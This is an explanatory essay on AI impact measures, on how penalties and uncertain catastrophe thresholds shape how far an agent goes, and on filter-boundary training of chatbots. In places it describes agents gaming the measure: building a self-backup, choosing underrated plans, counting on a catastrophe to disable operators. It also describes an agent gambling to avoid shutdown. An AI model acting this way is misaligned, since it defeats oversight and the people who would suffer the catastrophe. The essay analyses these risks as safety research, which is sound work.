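# Keeping an AI agent uncertain about where the catastrophe threshold lies

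## Why a known limit invites an agent to stop just short of it

An impact measure is a formula that measures, as a single number, how much an AI agent's actions change the world. AI safety researchers study these measures because nobody knows how to write down a complete and correct goal for a capable machine, and an agent whose goal has gaps should at least pursue it without disturbing much else. A designer can set a limit on this number and forbid or penalize anything above it.

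An agent that gains from having more impact, and knows exactly how much it is allowed, will tend to use the whole allowance. If the limit is set at the threshold of catastrophe, the agent will end up right beside that threshold. Designers might therefore keep the agent unsure where the threshold lies, in the hope that it will stay further back. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the agent is unsure about and what it stands to lose.

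### Measuring impact, and why catastrophes come first

The basic recipe is in Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. The agent maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task (curing a cancer, filtering spam), R is a penalty that grows with its impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They cap u, so that a spectacular result on the task cannot pay for unlimited impact, and they leave R uncapped. To get R they compare the world in which someone switches the AI on with the world in which nobody does. One of their suggestions is to track millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A machine that was taking over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of them.

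It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring an agent's impact. Alex Turner, who designed one of the better-known impact measures, goes through the options in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Comparing with the starting state penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted works at first, but the two worlds diverge and the agent develops strange incentives. An agent that once rescued a vase, for instance, keeps incurring a penalty as long as the vase stays whole. Turner's own measure counts how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, rather than how much it changes the physical world.

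A measure that also separated good effects from bad ones would be useful, but building one brings back the original difficulty of specifying which effects are bad. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. It is fine for people to notice that their cars are pink, but not for the paint to consist of tiny machines that keep replicating. Both are consequences of the finished task, and the obvious way to separate them is to know what people care about. The hope behind impact measures was that "few side effects" would be a simpler idea than "no bad effects" and so easier to specify. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on side effects for years, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values.

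Some designers therefore ask only that the measure block catastrophes, and don't much mind how it treats smaller harms such as a broken vase. In *Reframing Impact* (2019), Turner wants a measure that is easy to specify and gives catastrophic plans a very high number and reasonable plans a low one. A crude measure might manage that, and it would work whatever was wrong with the agent's goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the distinction precise in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it, which they call detrimental. How catastrophic an outcome is depends on how far it falls below that baseline, toward the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, roughly one where the agent has undone what people built up. Catastrophe on this scale comes in degrees, so a single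 threshold is a convenient simplification.

There is also a theoretical case for having a limit at all. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under these conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and the danger comes from the agent's competence. They also prove that, for some objective carrying only a little information, an agent that optimizes it weakly enough does better than an agent that knows nothing. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that a right amount of constraint exists but gives no way to find it.

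### An agent with a line at 60

Suppose impact runs from 0 to 100 and each unit of impact gains the agent one unit of whatever it maximizes. There is a line at 60, the agent knows this, and going past it costs the agent K. Stopping at x leaves it with

- x, if x is at most 60
- x − K, if x is more than 60.

Below the line, more is always better, so the best the agent can do there is 60. If it crosses, its best choice is to go to 100, which leaves it with 100 − K after the penalty. It therefore stops at 60 when K is more than 40. When K is 30, it goes to 100, because 70 beats 60. When K is a million, it stops at 60, just as it does when K is 41. A harsher penalty makes crossing less attractive but doesn't make the agent stop any further below the line.

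The numbers don't matter much, because whenever the gain keeps rising up to the limit, the best permitted choice is the limit itself. The argument fails if the gain runs out earlier, but a maximizer can nearly always find a use for a bit more impact. Even when an agent told to paint one car looks finished, at an impact of 5, say, it can use extra impact to become more certain that the car is painted. Arbital gives the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose self-replicating broomsticks keep filling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full.

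The form of the rule matters too. If the line is replaced with a penalty of μ on every unit of impact, as in U = u − μR, the agent nets 1 − μ per unit. It then does nothing if μ is above 1 and goes to 100 if μ is below 1, and no value of μ makes it stop at 40. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this danger in the obvious way of tuning their formula, which is to start with a huge μ and reduce it until the agent does something useful. The agent might do nothing for a million steps, and the next reduction might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

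A fixed penalty per unit of impact works better when returns diminish. If the gain from each further unit falls steadily from 1 at zero impact to 0 at 100, a penalty of 0.6 per unit stops the agent at 40, where the gain from another unit no longer exceeds the penalty. The agent's calculation includes no threshold, so it has no reason to stop just short of one. That problem arises with hard limits and with penalties that begin abruptly.

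An agent at 60 would be safe if the measure were perfect and the line were in the right place, but a small error in either can put it over. Suppose true impact is 5% higher than the reading. An agent at a reading of 60 is really at 63 and has crossed the line, while an agent at 40 is really at 42 and still safe. Or suppose the designer has put the line at 60 and the catastrophe begins at 55. The agent at 60 is already past that point, and the agent at 40 is still below it.

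An agent that searches through many plans will also tend to find the ones whose impact the measure underrates. If two plans both measure 60 but have true impacts of 60 and 80, an agent whose gain rises with true impact will pick the second. According to Arbital, any imperfect measure will probably create pressure toward loopholes of this kind. One of its examples is an agent that builds a backup of itself. Once the backup exists, it would do the same work if the agent did nothing, so the agent appears to have almost no impact compared with inaction, however large its true impact is. Staying well below the limit helps with small errors in the measure, but not with an error like this one.

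### The threshold, the cutoff and what the agent believes

In the example, "the line" is one number, but in practice it is several. The true threshold is the level of impact beyond which a catastrophe happens, a fact about the world that no designer sets. The cutoff is the level of measured impact at which the designer's rule penalizes or stops the agent. The agent has beliefs about both, and either belief can be wrong.

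If the true threshold is 70 and the cutoff is 60, an agent that knows and respects the cutoff has a safety margin of 10, by luck or by good design. An agent that wrongly thinks the cutoff is 65 incurs the penalty but doesn't cause the catastrophe. An agent that ignores the cutoff and wrongly thinks the threshold is 80 does cause it.

Uncertainty about the catastrophe threshold restrains an agent only if the catastrophe itself is bad by the agent's own standards, for instance because it would wipe out the agent's gains. If only the designer's penalty matters to the agent, it can be entirely unsure whether the catastrophe happens at 50 or at 90 and still stop at 60, because the penalty starts there. Proposals to make agents cautious through uncertainty are easy to misjudge if one overlooks this condition.

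The source of the uncertainty also matters. Uncertainty is natural when the designer doesn't know the true threshold either, which is surely the normal case for catastrophes, since no one can repeat one to find its threshold. It is manufactured when the designer creates it by withholding something from the agent or leaving something to chance. Manufactured uncertainty ends if the designer discloses the information or it leaks. Creating more of it doesn't show anyone where the catastrophe begins, so a designer who picks a cutoff at random between 40 and 60 still needs some reason to think that 60 is safe.

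There are three main proposals. The designer can draw the cutoff at random from a distribution, so that the agent knows at most the odds. The designer can fix a cutoff and keep it secret. Or the designer can give the agent a pessimistic belief, so that it acts as if the true threshold were near the low end of the plausible range. The first two create doubt about the cutoff, while the third deals with doubt that already exists about the threshold. How far back an unsure agent stops depends on the odds and on how bad crossing would be, and each proposal is worth using only if it works better than simply publishing a lower cutoff, say 40.

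### Starting low and raising the limit slowly

Turner's own method for setting the limit, published in February 2020, involves no secrecy. The operators give the agent an allowance R. In the strict version, the agent takes the highest-scoring plan whose impact is no more than R. In the version Turner prefers, it maximizes the plan's score minus the plan's impact divided by R, so a smaller R penalizes impact more heavily. The best plan is to do little or nothing when R is close to zero, while a very large R leaves the agent maximizing its score with no effective restraint. The operators start near zero, raise R a little at a time, and stop at the first plan that does the job well enough.

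This is the dial that worried Armstrong and Levinstein, and Turner's contribution is a condition under which turning it is safe. Scores run from 0 to 1. Take the impact of the mildest catastrophe and divide it by the impact of the largest reasonable plan, leaving out plans that have more impact than another without scoring higher. If this ratio is at least

(1 + α) / (score of the best reasonable plan − score of the worst)

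then no catastrophic plan becomes the agent's favorite until R is at least 1 + α times the level at which a reasonable plan did. If catastrophes have ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and the reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in score, α comes out at 2. The operators then have a factor of three to play with, which is generous if they move in small steps.

The strict version does better in the running example. The gain there is a straight line, so a penalty on impact gives the same jump from 0 to 100 as before, and Turner's condition correctly fails. But suppose a plan with an impact of 5 is good enough. Operators who raise a strict allowance one unit at a time find that plan when the allowance reaches 5, and stop. The agent is right up against its limit, just as it was at 60, but this hardly matters because the limit is now 55 units away from the catastrophe and a 5% error in the measure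 is only a quarter of a unit.

The approach therefore depends on a gap between the impact of useful work and that of a catastrophe. If the useful plan needs an impact of 55, slowly raising the allowance brings the agent to 55 and leaves it there. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that for some tasks there may be no gap, because the mere fact that an AI did something visible could be reported and discussed and end up affecting politics and the future of AI, which might already count as a large impact on their measure. Turner's measure, which is based on the agent's power to achieve goals, is more likely to place ordinary useful work far from catastrophes, at least if catastrophes generally require an agent to gain a lot of power. That condition is a conjecture, and any estimate of the ratio between the two impacts will be informal, however neat the theorem is.

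Turner himself points out two further weaknesses. The margin is relative, so it gives no protection if the first value of R is already too high. He suggests basing the unit on the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip. The second weakness is that once a small allowance has produced something useful, operators will be tempted to try a slightly larger one, and they have no formula for deciding when to stop.

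### Steering away from the line on purpose

Ordinary chatbots may already behave somewhat like the agent at 60. Many companies pair a language model with a safety filter, a second model that estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe and blocks the answer when that probability reaches some level. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, claim that training a model to avoid the filter often pushes its answers toward the filter's boundary. Filters make most of their mistakes there, blocking harmless answers and letting harmful ones through.

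The paper argues for this but doesn't measure it. In its decision model, showing an answer is worth the answer's usefulness minus t, and blocking an answer carries a penalty proportional to the chance that it was safe. With usefulness held constant, the value of an answer falls as t rises toward the boundary and climbs again beyond it, so an answer at the boundary has the lowest value. That is a good reason to avoid the boundary, but it doesn't establish that models end up there. Training that keeps rewarding a lower t would push answers past the boundary to the safe side, unless something such as usefulness pulled them back. The experiments compare the new method with untrained base models and include no model trained simply to avoid the filter.

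The method itself is easy to state. With u as a separate model's rating of how helpful the answer is, the reward is

- u − t, if t is below 0.5
- u + t, if t is 0.5 or more.

For a given u, answers just under the boundary get the lowest reward. Ball and Haupt fine-tuned four models on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of jailbreak attempts, harmful questions and ordinary requests. They had GPT-4.1 grade the models' answers to held-out prompts before and after training, with the filter in place both times.

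| Model | Helpfulness (1 to 4), before and after | Harmfulness (0 to 3), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13, 2.26 | 0.27, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72, 2.75 | 0.19, 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63, 2.66 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77, 2.71 | 0.14, 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in the smallest model and in Gemma, and fell slightly in the largest, though that drop could be chance. With the helpfulness rating removed and only distance from the boundary rewarded, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything.

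None of this requires uncertainty about the line. The training uses the filter's scores, and the model learns to stay away from a known boundary. So a designer can simply reward a model for keeping its distance from such a boundary.

The risk comes from the second half of the reward, which rewards clearly unsafe answers as well as clearly safe ones, on the assumption that the filter will catch the unsafe ones. As printed, the formula gives the unsafe ones a higher reward. For the same u, an answer that the filter rates as certainly unsafe gets u + 1, and one that it rates as certainly safe gets u. In a variant, Ball and Haupt rewarded models for answering unsafe prompts in a more blatantly unsafe way, so that the answers would be easier to filter. The filter blocked far more answers (305 instead of 33 for the largest model), but it still missed some. Harmfulness rose in three of the four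 models, and helpfulness fell in all of them.

With impact, there is usually no filter to catch an agent that goes far past the threshold. The counterpart of a blatantly unsafe answer is an agent that goes to 100, and by then the catastrophe has happened. Only the lower half of the method carries over, which is to penalize the agent for approaching the threshold from below. In the running example, a penalty of two units for every unit of impact above 40 is enough to make the agent stop at 40, even when it knows exactly where the penalty starts and where the threshold lies. This is equivalent to publishing a lower cutoff and has the same weakness, because the designer has to know roughly where the catastrophe begins to decide where the penalty should start.

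## How far an agent goes when it knows only the odds

Often nobody knows where a catastrophe begins, and the most anyone can tell the agent is the odds. The true threshold might, for example, be equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 80 on the scale of impact. One would expect an agent in this position to stay further back than an agent that knows the threshold is at 60. That expectation rests on four premises:

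- Crossing the threshold is bad by the agent's own standards.
- The threshold may lie just ahead.
- The agent would lose a lot by crossing, compared with what it gains by going on.
- The agent cannot cheaply find out more about where the threshold is.

The last premise is doubtful for a capable agent, which may be able to probe for the threshold, but we can assume for now that it holds. The other three premises can be combined in a single formula, which economists derived in the 1990s for planners who pump groundwater or emit greenhouse gases without knowing how much the system can withstand.

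### The stopping rule

Suppose the agent has reached an impact of x without a catastrophe and is considering a small further step. Its decision depends on three quantities:

- g(x), its gain per unit of further impact, which is 1 in the running example
- h(x), the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of further impact that the threshold lies just ahead, given that the agent hasn't crossed it so far
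- D(x), the loss, which is what the agent has if it stops at x minus what it is left with after a catastrophe there.

A step of size dx gains the agent g(x)dx and has a chance h(x)dx of costing it D(x). The step is worth taking as long as g(x) is greater than h(x)D(x), so the agent goes on until

g(x) = h(x)D(x).

The agent's beliefs about the threshold determine the hazard rate. If F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies below x, and f(x) is its density, then h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)). The agent divides by 1 − F(x) because reaching x safely rules out all lower values. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, the hazard rate is zero below 40. At 40 it jumps to 1/40 per unit, since 40 equally likely units lie ahead. An agent that has reached 60 safely has only 20 left, so its hazard rate is 1/20 per unit.

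The formula shows what happens when a premise fails. If the catastrophe means nothing to the agent, D(x) is zero and the agent goes all the way to 100, however high the hazard rate. The agent also takes the next step, however terrible the catastrophe would be, if it is sure the threshold isn't just ahead, because h(x) is then zero. If the loss is small, the product of h(x) and D(x) may never reach the gain. The rule depends on the odds that the threshold lies just ahead of the agent, not on the threshold's average position.

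Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, derived the rule for an aquifer that seawater will permanently ruin if the water falls below some unknown level. Their planner holds back because of the expected loss, which is the risk that pumping slightly more than nature replaces will ruin the aquifer at once, multiplied by the benefits the planner would otherwise keep receiving. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found the same pattern for greenhouse gases, where the danger comes from a rising quantity, as it does with an AI agent's impact.

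Liski and Salanié (2026) give a more general version in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* and credit the original result to Tsur and Zemel. In the simplest case, there is no delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié assume that the hazard rate never falls as the planner goes further, that the loss never shrinks, and that a catastrophe never leaves the planner better off than stopping would have. Under these assumptions, there is a single stopping point, and a planner that starts below it goes up to it.

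A planner that starts above the stopping point without having triggered a catastrophe usually stays where it is. Going further is too risky, and going back would give up benefits without making anything safer, because the planner already knows that every level up to its current one is safe. It retreats only if it has gone further than it would choose to go if there were no risk of catastrophe. A planner may therefore stay at any point within a range, which Tsur and Zemel call an equilibrium interval. An AI agent that reasons this way won't undo impact it has already had just because it is unsure about the threshold.

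Uncertainty also makes the size of the loss matter. In *Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002), a planner that knows the critical water level pumps down to it and stops, whether crossing it would mean a modest cleaning bill or the end of the aquifer. Likewise, the agent with a known line at 60 didn't change its behavior when the loss from crossing rose from 41 to a million. When the planner doesn't know the level, a bigger loss makes it stop sooner.

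### An agent that keeps its gains

Suppose the agent pays a penalty P if it causes the catastrophe but keeps everything it has gained. It chooses its level of impact once and cannot react to what happens. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. On average, choosing x leaves the agent with

- x, if x is at most 40
- x − P(x − 40)/40, if x is between 40 and 80
- x − P, if x is more than 80.

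Between 40 and 80, each unit of impact gains the agent 1 and adds 1/40 to its chance of incurring the penalty P, so going slightly past 40 isn't worthwhile if P is more than 40. But this stopping rule accounts only for the next unit of impact. Once the agent is past 80, it has certainly incurred the penalty, and further impact adds no more penalty. So it has to compare the 40 it gets by stopping at 40 with the 100 − P it gets by going to 100, and it stops only if P is more than 60.

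A line known to be at 60, as in the earlier example, holds the agent whenever the penalty is more than 40. Uncertainty can therefore help or do harm, depending on the penalty:

- If P is above 60, the agent stops at 40 instead of 60.
- If P is between 40 and 60, a known line at 60 would have held the agent, but uncertainty sends it all the way to 100.
- If P is below 40, the agent goes to 100 in either case.

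The middle range of penalties is the dangerous one. With a penalty of 50, an agent that goes to 100 ends up with 50, whether or not it knows where the threshold is. If it knows, it can do better by stopping just short of the threshold, which gives it 60. If it doesn't know, the most it can safely get is 40, so going to 100 is better. Uncertainty therefore reduces the reward for restraint without changing the reward for recklessness. This case also violates one of Liski and Salanié's assumptions, since the agent is better off after a catastrophe than if it had stopped at 40.

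An agent indifferent to the catastrophe responds only to penalties, so the figures above apply to it only if the designer penalizes the catastrophe itself. But someone must still be able to impose the penalty afterwards. An agent that expects the catastrophe to disable its operators can count on P being zero.

Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, studied a planner in nearly this position. They begin with the Tellico dam in Tennessee, a $100 million project that the US Supreme Court halted when it was almost complete, to protect a small fish called the snail darter. In their model, people benefit from diverting water out of a river, and the fish matters only because the planner pays a fine if it dies out. Once the fish is extinct, the planner can take as much water as it likes, so the fine restrains the planner only if it is larger than the gain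 from the extra water.

A planner that knows the critical water level lets the fish die out if the fine is slightly too small, but stops exactly at that level if the fine is slightly larger. When the planner doesn't know the level, its planned stopping point shifts smoothly as the fine grows instead of jumping.

This result differs from the sudden leap from 40 to 100 in the running example because Tsur and Zemel's planner sees the extinction when it happens and can change course, while the agent above chose its level once and for all. If the agent instead raises its impact a little at a time and notices any catastrophe, it then incurs the penalty P and continues to 100, since it has nothing left to avoid. Its net loss from a catastrophe at x is therefore only P − (100 − x). The hazard rate is 1/(80 − x), so for penalties between 20 and 100, the stopping rule gives a planned stop at 90 − P/2.

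| Penalty | Threshold known to be 60 | Threshold unknown, level chosen once | Threshold unknown, catastrophe visible: planned stop | Chance of catastrophe before that stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 88% |
| 50 | 60 | 100 | 65 | 63% |
| 70 | 60 | 40 | 55 | 38% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

With a penalty of 50, being able to see a catastrophe when it happens keeps the agent from going straight to 100, although it will still probably cause one. With a penalty of 70, the same ability makes the agent less careful because it knows it can adapt after a catastrophe. In both cases, the agent would not have crossed a threshold it knew was at 60.

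Some planners have reason to hurry toward the threshold. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, consider a planner drawing on a reserve that also fluctuates at random. When the reserve falls to an unknown tipping point, the planner is left with a less valuable version of the resource. In one of the three cases they identify, the planner would like to take a large amount at once, but only if this didn't carry it past the tipping point. Since it can't be sure of that, no policy is optimal, but it can get as close as it likes to the best possible result by extracting faster and faster to discover the tipping point as soon as possible.

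### An agent that loses everything

Now suppose that the catastrophe wipes out all the agent's gains and costs it a further L, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An agent that stops at x has an x% chance of crossing. On average it is left with

x(100 − x)/100 − Lx/100 = x(100 − L − x)/100,

which is highest at x = (100 − L)/2. The stopping rule gives the same answer, with a hazard rate of 1/(100 − x) and a loss of x + L. It doesn't matter here whether the agent picks its level once or moves up step by step, because after a catastrophe it has no more decisions to make. Nor is there any temptation to leap to 100, since an agent that crosses keeps nothing.

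If L is 60, the agent stops at 20. An agent that knew the threshold was at 50, the average, would safely go to 50. The uncertain agent stops earlier, but it accomplishes less than half as much and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. It takes that risk for an average gain of only 4 units, given an 80% chance of gaining 20 and a 20% chance of losing 60.

The agent's caution reflects its own stakes, and the people who would suffer the catastrophe may have much more to lose. If they value the agent's work as it does but put L at 10,000, they would want it to stay at 0. Making the agent care more about catastrophe lowers the risk, but it also reduces how much the agent does. With L at 90 it stops at 5 and has a 5% chance of catastrophe. With L at 98 it stops at 1, and from 100 upward it does nothing. Since the threshold could be anywhere from 0 up, every unit of impact adds a percentage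 point of risk, so no value of L can make the agent both useful and safe.

At the other extreme, an agent with an L of zero stops at 50, where it has an even chance of catastrophe. It can lose only what it has gained, which is nothing at the start. *Endangered aquifers* describes the same effect. A full aquifer that nobody taps yields no benefit, so a planner that would lose only the aquifer always draws it down somewhat. If the event carries a large enough separate penalty, the planner may never start drawing it down.

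An example in the groundwater paper shows that a cautious plan can still be dangerous. Tsur and Zemel assume a hazard rate that stays constant as the water level falls. With their numbers, a planner that faces an unknown threshold plans to lower a full aquifer only about 59% as far as it would if there were no threshold. This is a large concession to safety, but with the same numbers, there is still about a 69% chance that seawater ruins the aquifer before the planner reaches its stopping point. Tsur and Zemel later pointed out that the event may come before the planned stop. A planner that does reach it never learns whether it could safely have gone further.

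### Stopping at the lowest possible threshold

An agent runs no risk if it stops at the lowest value the threshold could have. In Liski and Salanié's model, it stops there if the expected loss from the next step already outweighs the gain. When all values in a range are equally likely, the hazard rate at the bottom is 1 divided by the width of the range. With a gain of 1 per unit, the loss from a catastrophe at the bottom must therefore be at least as large as the width for the agent to stop there.

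If the threshold lies between 40 and 80 instead of between 0 and 100, the agent that loses everything stops at 40 even if L is zero, because it has 40 units to lose and the range is 40 wide. This agent is both useful and safe, provided that its beliefs are right. It can use the stretch from 0 to 40 without any risk, and doing so gives it something to lose.

More uncertainty can make the agent less cautious. If the average threshold stays at 60 but the range runs from 20 to 100, the agent has only 20 to lose when it reaches 20, and the hazard rate there is just 1/80. With L at zero, it continues to 50, further than before, and its chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 38%. L would have to be at least 60 to make it stop at 20. A wider range spreads the probability more thinly, so the agent has less reason to think the threshold lies just ahead.

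The shape of the odds matters as well. In these examples the hazard rate jumps at the bottom of the range, as if someone knew that the threshold couldn't be at 39 but could easily be at 41. Real beliefs usually taper off. Suppose that the odds rise steadily from zero at 40 to a peak at 60 and fall back to zero at 80. The hazard rate at 40 is then zero, and the agent always goes at least a little further. For the agent that loses everything, the results are

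| Further cost L | Where the agent stops | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 43.8 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 40.4 | 0.02% |

With tapering odds and a very large loss, the agent stays close to the lowest possible threshold and takes a small but real risk. This is probably the best case one can realistically hope for, but it depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. If the threshold is at 35, an agent that confidently stops at 40 has already caused the catastrophe.

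### Dangers the agent cannot influence

All this assumes that the agent can avoid the danger by stopping. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, distinguish ignorance about a fixed threshold from events that depend on chance conditions, such as a disease outbreak that pollution makes possible and the weather triggers. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it has immediate effects, a planner that stays at its current level is safe. When chance plays a part, a level that has been harmless so far may still lead to the event, and the planner can only lower the risk.

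In the aquifer models, the planner's behavior depends heavily on whether it can lower the risk. If pumping makes the event more likely and each occurrence carries a fixed penalty, the planner pumps less than it would without the danger. If the risk is the same whatever the planner does, even a large fixed penalty has no effect on where the planner stops. If the event would end all future benefits, a constant risk makes the planner pump more, to collect what it can while the aquifer lasts.

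The same could happen with an AI agent that believed a catastrophe might come at any time regardless of its actions. Telling such an agent that the world is more fragile than it thought could make it hurry. A warning has to be about the effect of the agent's next step to encourage caution.

### Near a boundary whose position the agent knows

The remaining premise is that the agent has a lot to lose. Whether it does depends on what it can expect if it holds back. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, examines this in a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices whose results depend partly on chance. The agent's position is its distance from an irreversible catastrophe at 0. Unlike the planners above, the agent knows exactly where the catastrophe is and is uncertain only about the results of its moves. It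 is also risk-neutral, so it has no built-in dislike of risk and cares only about its average total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

At each step the agent can make a safe move, which changes its position by a fixed amount, or a risky one, which may win or lose. In what Chen calls growth, both moves improve its position on average, and the risky one improves it more. In one example, the safe move gains 1, while the risky move has a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30, for an average gain of 5.1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would always take the risky move. The agent that plans ahead plays safe in positions 1 to 30, where a single loss would bring it to the catastrophe, and gambles from 31 upward. With these numbers it never reaches the catastrophe, because a loss leaves it at 1 or more, and it then climbs back one unit at a time.

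This agent leaves a safety margin because a catastrophe would destroy its good prospects, even though it isn't told to leave one or penalized for getting close. But it can make the margin exactly the size of one bad loss only because it knows where the catastrophe threshold is.

In decline, both moves worsen the agent's position on average, the risky one more so. In Chen's example, the safe move loses 16, while the risky move has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50, for an average loss of 18. The safe move is better when looking one step ahead, but the agent gambles in the 16 positions nearest the catastrophe. From there, the safe move leads straight to the catastrophe, and only a win can postpone it. The penalty for the catastrophe is 100,000 in this example, so the agent isn't gambling because the penalty is small.

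Chen found these patterns by computing the best policy in 495 settings. In all 69 settings with decline, the agent gambled in the positions nearest the catastrophe. A simple learning algorithm that started with no knowledge of how the moves worked learned the same behavior in the two examples, so an agent doesn't need to calculate the best policy explicitly to act this way.

What Chen proves is narrower, and concerns growth far from the boundary. The theorem compares how much the value of the agent's future prospects falls after a loss with how much it rises after a win. As the agent moves away from the catastrophe, this ratio approaches

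(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z),

where r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win, and z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1.

Here p is the chance of winning and β is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. When losses are at least as large as wins, the ratio is always above 1. If wins and losses are the same size, p is 0.65 and β is 0.95, the ratio is 2.14, so a loss reduces the agent's prospects by about twice as much as a win improves them. Chen compares this with prospect theory, an account of human choice in which losses weigh roughly twice as heavily as gains.

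The proof also shows that the risky move is always best far from the boundary, so the agent is not cautious there. The fall and the rise both shrink toward zero as the distance grows, though their ratio stays above 1. The evidence for caution near the boundary comes from the computed settings and covers only agents whose prospects are good.

An AI agent might be in decline if, for example, it expected its operators to shut it down soon and cared about continuing. Even if it knew exactly where the boundary was and regarded crossing it as terrible, it could still take the gamble, because playing safe would lead to the same result.

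## Randomizing the cutoff

A designer can also deliberately make the cutoff uncertain by drawing it at random and penalizing the agent if its measured impact exceeds it. The agent may know the distribution, but it doesn't learn the drawn value until it has acted. This uncertainty restrains only an agent that cares about the penalty.

### From a cliff to a slope

If an agent knows the cutoff is 60, it receives no penalty for an impact of 59 and the full penalty for an impact of 61. If the designer instead draws the cutoff uniformly at random from 40 to 80, the agent has a 25% chance of a penalty at 50 and a 50% chance at 60. The expected penalty rises steadily from zero at 40 to the full amount at 80, so the agent weighs each further unit of impact in that range against a small increase in the expected penalty.

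Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked this out for companies that face vague legal rules, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, and learn only afterwards how strict the court is. If the fine is a fixed amount K, a company that chooses x expects to pay K times F(x), the probability that the standard lies below x. A company that is indifferent to risk keeps going until

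g(x) = K f(x),

where g(x) is its gain from the next unit and f(x) is the density of the standard at x. The density takes the place of the hazard rate here because the company chooses once and learns nothing along the way.

In this example, the agent's gain from each further unit of impact falls steadily from 1 at zero impact to 0 at 100, and the penalty for crossing the cutoff is 20. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80, each unit of impact in that range adds 0.5 to the expected penalty. The agent therefore stops at 50, where its gain per unit has also fallen to 0.5. If it had known the cutoff was at 60, it would have gone to 60.

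Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty can also make people less careful, and the same can happen with this agent. If the designer draws the cutoff from 20 to 100, the average is still 60, but each unit now adds only a quarter of a unit to the expected penalty, so the agent goes to 75. To bring it back to 50, the designer has to double the penalty to 40. In general, the penalty K must equal the agent's gain from the next unit at the desired stopping point, divided by the cutoff's probability density there, so doubling the width of the range doubles the penalty needed.

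### One draw or many

A designer can draw one cutoff for all of an AI agent's episodes (separate runs) or a new one for each episode. If cutoffs are drawn uniformly from 40 to 80, an agent that stays at 48 has a 20% chance of being above any given cutoff. When one draw covers ten episodes, the chance that the agent ever crosses the cutoff is still 20%. With an independent draw for each episode, it rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

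The average number of crossings is two in both cases, since with a single draw the agent crosses either ten times or never. An agent that cannot react therefore expects the same total penalty. An agent that can react does better with a single draw, because once it has reached 48 without crossing the cutoff, it can stay there without risk. When the designer draws a new cutoff each time, an agent that already knows the distribution learns nothing about the next cutoff from past success.

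Fresh draws are much harsher if the first crossing ends the agent's work. An agent that stays at 48 then has only an 11% chance of getting through ten episodes. But shutdown doesn't deter an agent in the last episode if it keeps its gains and has no further plans.

Drawing a new cutoff each time can also work against the designer. Suppose the cutoff decides whether operators approve a plan, and the agent submits one with an impact of 72, which has a 20% chance of passing. If the agent can resubmit the plan under a new cutoff each time, the plan has an 89% chance of passing within ten attempts. The operators can prevent this by using the same cutoff for every version of a plan.

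### Applicants who game the rule

Much of the theory of randomized rules comes from strategic classification, the study of people who change what a decision-maker sees about them, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards. Podimata (2025) surveys the field in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and distinguishes gaming, which changes only the data, from real improvement, which changes how qualified the applicant is.

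*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers only gaming. A rule-setter announces a probability of acceptance for each value of a single feature, such as a test score. Applicants know these probabilities but not how their own case will turn out. Acceptance is worth 1 to them, and they raise their score if this adds more to their chance of acceptance than it costs.

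In their example, scores run from 1 to 100, and applicants with 50 or more are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses a third for each point they add to their score. If the Jury accepts everyone from 50 up, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores to 50 and get in. If it publishes a cutoff of 52 instead, an applicant at 49 would lose 1 to gain 1, so they don't try. Every decision is now correct, but qualified applicants at 50 and 51 have to lose two thirds and one third, respectively, to reach the cutoff.

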